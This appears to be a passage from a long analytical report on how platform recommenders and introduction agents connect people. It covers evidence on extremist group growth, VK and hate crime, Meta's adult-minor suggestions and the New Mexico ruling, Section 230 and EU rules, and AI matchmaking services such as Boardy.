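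Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that the original work did not test the model on real events, and they question its assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, people sometimes act when too few others have, and sometimes hold back when enough have. When these errors averaged about 3%, outcomes became more predictable, and groups with nobody willing to go first could start anyway. The effects were much stronger in larger groups. So a gathering of thousands may not need a particular instigator, though the town's petition did.

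Recommenders probably help a group less in finding its first few members than in finding later ones, since Facebook's recommender leaves out very small groups. Founders usually have to invite the first members themselves.

### Facebook's 64% figure

In 2016, Monica Lee, a researcher and sociologist at Facebook, examined large German political groups on the site and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small number of extremely active users had disproportionate influence. She wrote in a presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article by Horwitz and Seetharaman, made the figure public in May 2020.

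The figure counts joins, so someone who joined six extremist groups is counted six times. The Markup's *Facebook Says “Technical Issues” Were the Cause of Broken Promise to Congress* (2021) restates it as 64% of new members, which is a different quantity. The newspaper article doesn't explain how Facebook decided that a join was "due to" a tool. It most likely means that the person clicked "join" on a suggestion.

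On that reading, the 64% figure has the same weakness as counting clicks on Who to Follow. It does not estimate how many members would not have joined without the suggestion. Some people who clicked would have joined anyway. Others may have been invited by someone who joined through a suggestion, and the figure leaves them out.

The 64% figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary groups. If suggestions produced the same share of joins to gardening groups, the figure would reflect how people generally found groups on Facebook in 2016, rather than any tendency of the software to favour extremist groups. The software would still have brought many people into extremist groups. Lee concluded in the presentation that "our recommendation systems grow the problem", and other employees told the reporters that the problems were not unique to Germany or to groups.

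Facebook declined to tell the reporters how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said the company had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today", with better policies and a stronger team working on harmful content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that February that Facebook tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing.

The company had considered changing the suggestions themselves. In 2017 and 2018, a team called Common Ground found that some groups, often ones built around a hobby, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to encourage hostility to outsiders. One proposal was to suggest a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. The team warned that its proposals might reduce the time people spent on the site, and called some of them "antigrowth". According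 to Horwitz and Seetharaman, senior executives largely shelved the research, and the team disbanded. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief who vetted such proposals, said he had approved some changes and wanted the side effects of others examined more rigorously.

### The promise to stop suggesting political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The company repeated this on 11 January 2021, five days after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol.

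The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, checked whether Facebook had stopped suggesting political groups, using a panel of more than 1,900 American users whose web browsers automatically sent it the groups Facebook suggested. It classed a group as political from its name, description, rules and, where possible, recent posts. In December 2020, when Facebook had supposedly stopped, 12 of the 100 groups it suggested most often to the panel were political. Among panellists who had voted for Trump, about a quarter of the top 100 were political, including half of the top ten. Among those who had voted for Joe Biden, 15% of the top 100 were political. The 115 panellists who had not voted had no political groups in their top 100.

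These were mostly fan clubs for politicians and commentators, so the test doesn't measure suggestions of extremist groups. But some of them contained extreme material. Facebook suggested one group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", which had 58,000 members, to 19% of the Trump voters. A week before the riot, an administrator posted an event there called "#StormTheCapitol". The panel had only 508 Trump voters, and it was older, whiter and better educated than the country, so the percentages may not hold for Facebook as a whole. They still show that the promised halt had not happened.

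When Facebook suggested a political group to Trump voters on the panel, the group included one of their friends only 1.4% of the time. For Biden voters, the figure was 2.4%. Meta says its software bases some suggestions on friends' memberships, but these suggestions must have drawn mostly on something else, such as the topics people had looked at. Software of this kind can lead people to like-minded strangers with whom they have no mutual contacts.

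Facebook told Senator Ed Markey that "technical issues" in designating and filtering groups had let some political groups remain eligible for suggestion. Suggestions of political groups to the panel almost stopped on 29 January 2021, three days after the company received his letter. The sudden drop allows a rough estimate of how many members the suggestions had been adding. The "Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club", named after Trump's press secretary, gained about 440 members a day while Facebook was suggesting it to one in five Trump voters on the panel. Between 19 January and 10 February it gained about 300 a day. If the loss of suggestions caused the whole decline, they had been adding about 140 members a day, about a third of the group's earlier growth.

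But Trump left office on 20 January and McEnany lost her job, which probably made her fan club less appealing. Daily growth in "Dan Bongino Fans", named after a conservative commentator, fell by 93%. It also fell by 40% in a fan club for the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose party had just won, so disappointment among Trump's supporters can't be the whole explanation. Interest in politics may have faded after a tense two months. The Markup found slower growth across 16 suggested groups, but it had no similar groups that Facebook kept suggesting, so it couldn't tell how much growth would have slowed anyway.

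It was also hard to decide which groups the filter should leave out. Facebook looked at a group's title, description and content. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future asked whether it would treat LGBTQ support groups and church groups as political, and warned that activists without an advertising budget would lose the most. Shutting off the suggestions keeps some people from finding dangerous groups, but it also keeps others from finding people who could help them.

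Meta had been showing people less political content since 2021, but on 7 January 2025 it announced that it would bring such content back for those who seemed to want it, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). An early version of Meta's policy page did not include group suggestions among the places where political recommendations might appear. The policy in force in 2026, *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, adds "Groups You Should Join" to the list. Users can adjust how much political content they receive. Meta says that its software still drops groups that break its rules, so the change affects lawful political groups, including fringe ones.

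### Recruiting by invitation

The Facebook group "Stop the Steal" shows how fast a movement can grow when people do the recruiting. Trump supporters who believed that his opponents were rigging the 2020 US election started it on election night. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, it gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, and Facebook removed it on 5 November. Similar groups replaced it. An internal task force later studied how they had grown, and BuzzFeed News published its report in full in 2021.

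The task force found that 67% of joins to Stop the Steal groups came through invitations. A tiny number of people sent a large share of these, with 0.3% of inviters responsible for 30% of invitations. If 10,000 people had sent invitations, 30 of them would have sent nearly a third. Assuming that people accepted these invitations as often as any others, this handful brought in about a fifth of all members. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of the 137 also ran other Stop the Steal groups. (The accompanying news story credits these 137 with the whole 67%, but in the full text that figure covers everyone's invitations.)

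The people who sent the most invitations were often strangers to those they invited. Among them, 73% had seen more than half of their friend requests refused, which suggests that many befriended people in bulk to invite them. Most had probably also disguised where they lived. But 82% of all inviters had invited fewer than ten people each, and about a third of members had joined without an invitation. The task force concluded that the movement combined deliberate recruitment with ordinary enthusiasm, which made it hard to classify.

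Facebook had already limited invitations to 100 per person per day after seeing groups opposed to pandemic lockdowns grow in the same way. During the Stop the Steal surge, it also temporarily stopped some people from adding more than 30 new friends an hour to new groups. The task force judged these limits only partly effective. Under the daily limit, a person could still invite 500 people in five days.

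Removing groups had mixed effects. Of the groups that members joined after Facebook disabled a Stop the Steal group, 20% supported the "Patriot Party", a planned new party for Trump. Facebook therefore restricted groups that many people joined straight after a removal. The overlap between the two movements stayed small. Among the groups Facebook acted against, only 6.5% of Patriot Party group members came from Stop the Steal groups. The task force attributed this to lessons it had learned earlier, but it also noted that the two movements were rivals, so removing one may have helped the other.

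The German figures may not hold for extremist groups in general. In Germany, recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of joins, but suggestions can account for at most about a third of joins to the Stop the Steal groups. The true share is probably lower, since people who joined on their own may have searched for the group or followed a link. Facebook was also supposed to be suppressing political suggestions by then. Groups can therefore grow very large without much help from a recommender, at least when the cause is already famous and widely covered in the news. Obscure fringe groups without a well-known name to search for may depend far more on suggestions.

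The company called the document "not a definitive report" and said it came from one of many teams studying what had happened. The task force noted that human rights movements may use the same techniques to grow quickly, and treated rapid growth as a warning sign only when it came with hatred and incitement in the groups.

### VK and hate crime in Russia

None of the Facebook figures connects gathering online with violence. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to connect the two for VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. In 2011, VK had 55 million users in Russia, compared with Facebook's 6 million.

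They began with a model of how people's opinions change. In each period, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their old opinion, with weight *ω*, and the opinions of the people they interact with, plus a random nudge. A share *τ* of these interactions takes place on social media, and a share *h* of those is with people who think exactly as they do. The other interactions are with random people from the same city. In the long run, the variance of opinions in the city is

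*σ*² = *σ*ₑ² / (1 − (*ω* + (1 − *ω*)*τh*)²)

where *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the random nudges. The nudges push people's opinions apart, and contact with ordinary opinion pulls them back together. Time spent with like-minded people weakens that pull. With *ω* at 0.9 and no social media, suppose 2.3% of a city holds opinions beyond some extreme point on one side. If people then do 40% of their interacting on social media, half of it with the like-minded, the share beyond the same point rises to 3.6%, although the average opinion stays where it was.

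The model also covers crimes that need an accomplice. If 1% of residents would take part in an attack, a random encounter between two residents pairs two willing people 1 time in 10,000. If 2% would, it does so 4 times in 10,000. Doubling the share of willing residents therefore doubles the number of potential lone attackers but quadruples these chance pairings. Social media replace some random encounters with contact between like-minded people, but someone at the other end of Russia is no use as an accomplice. In a city with many extremists, more of their online contacts will live nearby. The model therefore predicts that social media will increase hate crime most where xenophobia was already common.

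#### How the researchers isolated VK's effect

Bursztyn and colleagues relied on an accident of VK's history, because directly comparing cities with many VK users and cities with few would be misleading. Such cities also differ in their residents' age and wealth, and in much else. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 as a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. His fellow students brought in their friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got VK sooner, and still had more users years later.

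The researchers used these students' home cities as an instrumental variable, as the LinkedIn team did with random versions of its software. Cities that send many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers controlled for how many had studied there a few years before or after Durov. Only the number from his own cohort predicted how many people in a city used VK.

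The study covered 625 cities with more than 20,000 people, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Its data on violent hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 came from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation, and the researchers read each description to find out how many people took part. To measure earlier nationalism, they used the vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party that won 9.2% nationally in 2003, before VK existed.

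#### One attacker or several

In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to an estimated 21.7% more hate crimes. VK had no clear effect on the total number of hate crimes in the cities where Rodina had done worst, and the researchers found no consistent effect for all cities combined.

| Hate crimes in the most nationalist cities | Estimated rise for 10% more VK users | 95% range |
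|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 5% to 47% |
| By one person | 13% | −2% to 43% |
| By several people | 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Ethnic, by one person | 12% | 0% to 36% |
| Ethnic, by several people | 16% | −1% to 40% |

The larger rise in crimes by several people fits the idea that VK helped would-be attackers find accomplices. But the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance, and for ethnic crimes the difference is small. Crimes by lone attackers seem to have risen too, which accomplices can't explain. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that VK changed people's views and also helped some of them coordinate. They add that an online group may give a lone attacker information or encouragement.

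A separate survey gives some support to the claim about views. In 2018, 4,447 people in 124 cities reported how many statements on a short list they agreed with, without saying which. For a random half, the list had an extra statement about feeling "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". The difference between the two halves' averages showed that about 38% agreed with it, although only 33% admitted this when asked directly. Where VK had 10% more users, the share who agreed was an estimated 9.5 percentage points higher. This effect is surprisingly large for a modest difference in use, and its 95% range runs from just below zero to about 20 points. The share of people who hid their dislike also rose with VK use. If these estimates are right, VK made xenophobes easier to find online while more of them hid their views offline.

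In the hate crime analysis, the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use was fairly weak, which makes the estimates less reliable, so the researchers calculated ranges that allow for this. SOVA might also have recorded more hate crimes because VK made them more visible. That would probably matter most in small towns with few newspapers, but the estimates grew when the researchers left out smaller cities. They also repeated the analysis for 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had any effect, and found no rise linked to later VK use in nationalist cities, though SOVA's records for those years are incomplete.

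The study measures everything that came with VK, including messages, news, groups and reunions with old classmates, so it does not isolate the effect of a recommender. The kind of coordination it describes is not always harmful. The researchers took their method from an earlier study of VK and political protest, and they cite several papers in which social media helped people organise protests.

### Recent audits

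In December 2024, the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors hate groups, published an outside audit of the "similar channels" that Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, suggests to its users. According to the BBC's *Telegram pushes extremist groups to users*, the researchers examined 28,000 channels and found that Telegram would suggest extreme channels to people looking at mundane topics. Channels about one kind of extremism, such as anti-government conspiracy theories, led to channels about others, such as antisemitism and white nationalism.

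If so, the feature could connect fringe groups with each other as well as with newcomers. But a map of suggestions doesn't show how many people follow them, or whether those people were already looking for such material. If the software measures similarity by shared subscribers, some of the links will reflect an overlap that existed before the suggestion. Following a channel is also more like reading a newsletter than joining a group, so it doesn't necessarily introduce people to each other.

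Audits that use automated accounts come closer to testing the software's influence. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew (2025)* describes one from the 2022 American midterm elections. The researchers chose ten starting accounts and set up two automated accounts for each. Twice a day, one account in each pair followed six accounts suggested by Twitter's Who to Follow feature, while the other followed six that its contacts had retweeted. The accounts did nothing else, so differences within a pair come from how each account found new contacts. In the similar Twitter audit cited by Zhao and colleagues, Who to Follow led to less politically uniform networks, which suggests that link recommenders don't always gather like-minded people more tightly than users do by themselves. But partisan views are more common than fringe beliefs, and an automated account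 accepts suggestions that a person might ignore.

Some studies of recommended videos have found no drift towards the fringe, or a drift away from it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes early studies of YouTube that found its recommendations led to more extreme videos, and later ones that found a drift towards mainstream or moderate videos, which are often more popular. A large study of YouTube's short videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election found that the recommender quickly moved viewers on to entertainment and other non-political topics. Another study found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos even when the accounts had started with left-leaning ones.

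Software that favours popular videos will tend to steer people away from fringe videos, because few people watch them. Group suggestions may not work that way, since Facebook's software also scores a group on how similar its members are to the user. A finding that video recommendations steer people away from the fringe is therefore weak evidence that group suggestions do the same. Group suggestions are also hard to study, because Facebook doesn't publish data on which groups it suggests to whom.

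### How far each study isolates the recommender

The studies differ a great deal in how closely they measure what a recommender adds.

| Evidence | What it compares | Why the recommender's effect remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 64% figure | Joins through suggestions and through other routes | Nobody measured how many people would have joined anyway |
| The Markup's growth figures | The same groups before and after suggestions stopped | The presidency changed hands in the same weeks |
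| Stop the Steal report | Joins by invitation and without one | Suggestions, searches and shared links fall into the same category |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Cities with more and fewer VK users for largely accidental reasons | The estimate covers the whole platform |
| SPLC's Telegram audit | Channels and the channels listed as similar | No users took part |
| Audits with automated accounts on Twitter | Accounts that followed suggestions and accounts that followed retweets | The accounts accept everything and do nothing else |

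The VK study gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect but the least evidence about recommenders. The Markup's figures come closest to showing what happens to a group when a platform stops suggesting it, but they cover fan clubs with tens or hundreds of thousands of members, which people had little trouble finding.

A platform could settle much of this by withholding group suggestions from a random sample of users for several months and counting every group they joined, however they found it. But people who saw suggestions would invite some who didn't, and the resulting error could be large in groups that grow mainly by invitation, as Stop the Steal did. Switching suggestions off for whole towns or regions would reduce the error, because most people's friends live nearby, but it would help least with fringe groups, whose members may be spread across the country.

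## When an introduction does harm, and who answers for it

Introductions can do harm in two ways. In a harmful match, one party harms the other, as when a dating app introduces a widower to a swindler. In a harmful coalition, people cooperate in a way that benefits them and harms outsiders, as when two gravel suppliers meet through a business network and agree to stop undercutting each other. Counting how many members a suggestion brings to a group doesn't measure either kind of harm.

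### What double consent can't prevent

Double consent protects Ana from unwanted contact, because she can turn down a stranger whose profile worries her before he can write to her. It doesn't protect the town that buys the gravel, because both suppliers gladly agree to the introduction and nobody asks the town.

Suppose the suppliers used to sell the town 100 truckloads a year at $50 each, and each load cost them $40. After they meet, they charge $60, and the town buys only 80. Their combined profit rises from $1,000 to $1,600. The town pays $800 more for the loads it still buys. If the 20 loads it gives up were worth $55 each to it on average, it also loses about $100 on those. The town's total loss of $900 is larger than the suppliers' gain of $600.

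A platform is also less likely to find out about a harmful coalition. The widower can report the swindler, and the app can trace the report to the match it suggested, but the town may never learn that its suppliers know each other. The suppliers accept the introduction at once and write to each other for years, so a company that judges suggestions by acceptance and later engagement would count this one among its best.

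Double consent also protects people from harmful matches less than it seems to. People decide based on what they know about each other, and swindlers lie. The rule can even raise the share of dangerous people among those who agree to meet. Suppose an app suggests 100 men to Ana, and 2 of them are dangerous, but their profiles don't show it. The dangerous men say yes to every woman, while the other 98 say yes to 20% of the women they see. About 20 of the 98 will agree to meet Ana, along with both dangerous men, which raises the dangerous share from 2% to about 9%. If Ana then accepts half of those who said yes, she will on average meet one dangerous man instead of hearing from two. The rule has still helped her, but each man she meets is more likely to be dangerous than a man picked at random from the app.

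A consent rule isn't enough to protect children, because an adult can pose as a teenager and the law generally doesn't accept a young child's agreement to sexual contact.

### Harmful to whom?

Nearly all cooperation causes somebody some loss. Two friends who open a bakery take customers from the bakery across the street. The definition of a harmful coalition therefore needs a standard for which losses count, and a workable standard is surprisingly hard to find.

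Like the gravel ring, a trade union is a group of sellers who agree not to undercut one another. In 1806 a Philadelphia jury convicted a group of shoemakers of criminal conspiracy for combining to raise their wages. American law now protects workers who organise and largely exempts unions from the competition rules that forbid price-fixing. People who defend treating the two differently argue that a single worker has little power against an employer, while the gravel suppliers need no help against the town.

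Dissidents who meet to plan a strike against a dictator harm the officials who would lose their posts, and they break their country's law. Vigilantes who patrol a neighbourhood and beat suspected burglars believe they are protecting people outside their group, and burglaries may fall. But they harm the suspects, some of whom are innocent.

| A coalition counts as harmful if... | Trade union | Dissidents | Price-fixing ring | Vigilantes |
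|---|---|---|---|---|
| any outsider loses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it breaks local law | Not in most democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it uses force or fraud | No | Not if peaceful | Only if it fakes competing bids, for example | Yes |
| total losses exceed total gains | Disputed | Probably not | Usually | Disputed |

Local law is the easiest test to apply, but software that applied it everywhere would help a secret police force keep dissidents apart. Comparing total losses with total gains avoids that problem, but nobody can calculate them at the moment of an introduction, and people would disagree about what to count. A test of force and fraud, plus a short list of forbidden agreements such as price-fixing, gives the answer most people in a democracy would probably want in all four cases. That test would still rule out an armed uprising against the dictator, which some of the same people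 might support.

These tests also assume that the introducer knows what people intend to do together. A platform that suggests a group to someone usually knows only that the person resembles the group's members.

When a system introduces children to adults who seek them out for sex, people don't dispute the standards for judging harm as they do in other cases. The court record on these matches is also unusually detailed.

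### Adults and minors on Instagram and Facebook

In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, partly over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The case had two trials in 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid set out the evidence in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

Meta's internal tests in June 2019 showed that users who followed minors' accounts would receive suggestions of similar accounts, as well as photos of teenagers. According to the document describing those tests, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 a Meta employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections".

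A recommender can produce this result without anyone intending it. If it suggests accounts similar to those a user already follows, it will suggest more children to an adult who follows children. Arturo Bejar, a former senior director of engineering at the company, testified that a product good at connecting people with their interests will also do this for someone whose interest is little girls.

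Both figures are more than five years old. The ruling doesn't explain how Meta identified groomers, or how often Instagram suggested teenagers to other adults, so the 26% doesn't show how much more often it suggested them to groomers. The 80% is one employee's remark in a chat and, like Facebook's 64% figure for extremist groups, doesn't show how many of the connections would have happened anyway. Some of these adults would have found children by searching or by reading comments. But an adult can't search by name for a child they don't know, so suggestions probably matter more here than they do for a famous political cause.

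Biedscheid concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents cause the most significant harm involving sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate images), grooming and similar exploitation. He contrasted Facebook and Instagram with WhatsApp, which doesn't recommend people or content and which he found was not a contributing cause. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because WhatsApp differs from the other two in many ways, including how people find each other. The state's own representative also testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat, which Meta doesn't own, for sextortion.

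An expert witness estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. The estimate covers every platform and every route, and no witness the judge cites estimated how many of those cases began with a suggestion.

In the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), Meta replied that it works hard to keep people safe, has been open about how difficult it is to identify and remove "bad actors", and will defend itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts". Biedscheid credited Meta with significantly improving its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. Meta's Teen Accounts already limit who can contact users under 18.

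### What the New Mexico court ordered

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The violations concerned what Meta told young people about the risks of its platforms, so the verdict was not a ruling on friend suggestions.

Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, and to introduce safeguards for five years. He shortened the 15-year plan the state had proposed. He also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame.

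The state had asked the court to stop Meta recommending minors' accounts to adults, according to Fortune (2026), and the judge agreed. Under the order:

- Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who has no connection with them.
- Adults can still search for a particular young person by name or username, so that relatives and family friends can find them.
- Adults without a connection to a young person may not send them messages.
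- Accounts of users under 18 are private by default, and Meta may not recommend private ones at all.

Read literally, the last rule would also stop Instagram from suggesting a teenager's private account to classmates. A pupil who has just changed schools would have to ask classmates for their usernames. This is a drawback, but a small one compared with the harm the rule addresses.

The order contains no equivalent ban on suggesting adults to teenagers, although the judge found that the software did this too. Facebook's default setting limits a young user's friends to others under 18, but Instagram could still suggest that a teenager follow an adult's account. A complete ban on Instagram would also prevent it from suggesting singers, athletes and journalists, which may explain the omission.

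All of these rules depend on knowing people's ages. An adult who claims to be 15 would get suggestions as if they were 15. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect children's personal data to verify their ages. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the safeguards would apply only in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

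The state also wanted Meta to train its recommendation software for minors to pursue "integrity" rather than engagement. Biedscheid was willing to rule on who may be introduced to whom, but he refused this request. He found it vague, and thought that dictating how the software displays content would probably violate both constitutional free speech protections and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

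The safeguards appear to be on hold. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Meta asked the court on 8 September to vacate both judgments, and that the court stayed the judgment. The $25 billion penalty in that title comes from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation. In August, Meta also settled with 52 other attorneys general, not including New Mexico's, over harm to teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

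### Whose act is a suggestion?

Under Section 230, enacted in 1996, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If Ben posts a libel on Facebook, his victim can sue Ben but not Facebook. For friend and group suggestions, the dispute is whether "You may know Carl" is information from Carl, who supplied his name and photograph, or from Facebook, which chose to show them to Ben.

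In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook had helped Hamas, partly by suggesting friends and groups that brought its supporters together. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for Facebook by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided which material to show to which readers, and that using software to do this more effectively, and so produce more matches between people, is still publishing.

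The chief judge, Robert Katzmann, agreed that Section 230 protected Facebook when it hosted Hamas's posts, but thought it did not when Facebook suggested friends and groups. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who calls an author and says he has read everything the author has published or said online, has done the same for another writer, and thinks the two would get along. The acquaintance passes on the other writer's photograph and contact details, and later calls back with more names. Katzmann thought one might call this man a matchmaker, but hardly the publisher of the other writers' work.

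Later courts have mostly sided with the platforms when individuals sue. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy joined Grindr, a dating app for gay men, by claiming to be an adult, and the app matched him with men who sexually assaulted him. A federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 barred his claims. The case shows that the protection can cover harmful matches even when an app's purpose is to introduce people.

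The plaintiff in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) was the daughter of one of the nine people whom a white supremacist murdered at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She argued that Facebook's software had radicalised the killer. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that Section 230 barred her claims about the material the software had shown him. It rejected her argument about suggestions of extremist groups because she had not alleged enough to connect those suggestions with the murders. Katzmann's question therefore did not decide the part of the case to which it was most relevant.

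The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has taken a different view of recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge". The court treated TikTok's choice of that video as the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on that decision, among others, when it rejected Meta's defence in August 2026. It found no binding precedent on the point, and as a state trial court it can't set one for other states.

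The state's lawyers had prepared for this argument. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, they deliberately sued Meta over how it designed and maintained its products, not as a publisher.

New Mexico also had an easier task than the plaintiff in Charleston, who had to connect particular suggestions with one man's crime. The state had to show that Meta's platforms contributed substantially to statewide harm, and figures about many introductions are useful evidence of that. A private person harmed by a coalition will usually be in the Charleston plaintiff's position, and will rarely know what the software suggested to whom.

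### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, deals more with how platforms must manage their software than with whose speech a suggestion is. It defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests specific information to users or determines how prominently it appears, which seems broad enough to include a list of suggested friends.

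Online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, must explain in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations, why those factors matter, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. For friend suggestions, this option could have drawbacks as well as benefits, because software that doesn't use anyone's contacts or behaviour might have little to suggest beyond accounts that are already famous.

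The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their services, including their recommenders, contribute to serious risks, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public security or minors. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, for example by changing the software. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend making minors' accounts private by default to reduce contact from strangers.

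One advantage of this approach against harmful coalitions is that the regulator can act without tracing a particular crime to a particular suggestion. But a coalition's victims may gain little directly. The Act lets users of a service seek compensation when a breach harms them, but the victims may not be users, in which case they would have to rely on national law. A platform also keeps its general protection from liability for illegal material it hosts until it knows about the material and fails to act. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that recommending videos according to users' preferences doesn't by itself show that a platform knows a particular video is illegal.

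The European Commission has already punished a human introducer under competition law. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for companies that were fixing the prices of chemicals used in plastics, took part in some of the meetings, and supplied the companies with sales data. It sold none of the chemicals. The Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. Unlike a platform that suggests one gravel supplier to another, AC-Treuhand knew exactly what its clients were doing.

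### Should a platform answer for its suggestions?

Platforms have a good argument that liability would change whom they introduce. Facebook can't check the intentions of everyone it might suggest, and a court would judge it after the fact, based on one terrible case. The safest response would be to stop suggesting anyone who looks unusual. That would exclude extremists, but also dissidents, patients with stigmatised diseases and members of small religions, who have the most to gain from finding one another. Biedscheid accepted that social media helps marginalised people build communities when they lack safe ones offline. According to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*, Meta also warns that verdicts against it will erode free speech.

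The argument on the other side begins with the point that nobody asked for the suggestion. No user wrote "You may know Carl", and without the software Ben might never have heard of him. The platform also has records that neither the victim nor the police can see, such as how many of an adult's suggestions lead to children. If it can't be sued, it has less reason to look at them. Meta's staff discussed the problem in 2019 and 2020, and the strictest version of the remedy came from a court in 2026.

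Treating a suggestion as the platform's own act would not make the platform liable for everything that follows. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered claims that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul, partly by recommending content from the attackers' organisation. It ruled unanimously for the companies, without relying on Section 230, because their software matched content with users in the same way whatever the subject, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies knowingly took part in the attack. This weakens the fear that platforms would face overwhelming liability if Katzmann's view prevailed, at least for claims of aiding a crime. Negligence claims require less knowledge, so the fear is more justified there.

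Katzmann's distinction seems the more natural reading for suggestions of people, since introducing people is different from carrying their words. It matters most for harmful matches, where a platform can know that one side is a child and can easily exclude the whole category. For harmful coalitions, the harder obstacle is usually knowledge. An ordinary link recommender has no information about why two suppliers might want to talk, but an agent that has asked its user what the introduction is for may have as much information as AC-Treuhand did.

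## AI agents that make introductions

Several companies already run AI agents that interview people and then introduce them to investors, employees or dates. Forethought sketches a further step, "background networking", in which agents would search all the time, including for contacts their users had not thought to look for.

### From a wish to a meeting

Suppose Dina, a nurse who works nights, can't find anyone to look after her daughter. In Forethought's design, she can tell her agent about the problem or let the agent work it out from her messages and search history. The agent might then ask whether she would look after someone else's child in return.

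A parent's agent enters what she wants and what she can offer in the registry. A search might then show her as a parent in the north of the city who works nights and has Sundays free, without her name or employer. If that suits Tariq, a hospital porter with a young son, their agents can tell the two parents about each other or also propose a time for a call. Groups can register too, so a parents' cooperative with two free places could find both families.

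A small registry isn't much use. If 1 person in 10,000 could solve Dina's problem, a registry of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including someone who could. A registry of 300,000 would include about 30, though many of them might live too far away. Forethought suggests starting with a single community, or with recruiters and organisers who already introduce people by hand.

Forethought expects people to pay for good introductions, much as they pay brokers. It is harder to charge for forming a new group, and for this Forethought points to the dominant assurance contract. Suppose a night nursery needs ten families paying $30 a month, and nobody wants to commit first. An organiser promises that if fewer than ten sign up, those who did pay nothing and receive $5 each. Signing up is then worthwhile whatever the others do, provided the nursery is worth more than $30 a month to the family.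 The organiser loses money on groups that fail and recovers it from groups that succeed.

### Services operating now

Boardy is an AI agent that makes introductions for founders, investors and job seekers. According to its website, it talks to each user about their work and the help they need, then looks for a match among the people it has already spoken to. It introduces two people only if both agree, and then books the meeting. Users can reach it through WhatsApp, text message, email, LinkedIn or X, or from inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

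By late 2026 the company counted more than 286,000 people in its network and 336,768 introductions. If everyone it introduced is in the network, that averages about 2.4 introductions per person, since each introduction involves two people. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many introductions led to a job or an investment, or how many would have happened anyway.

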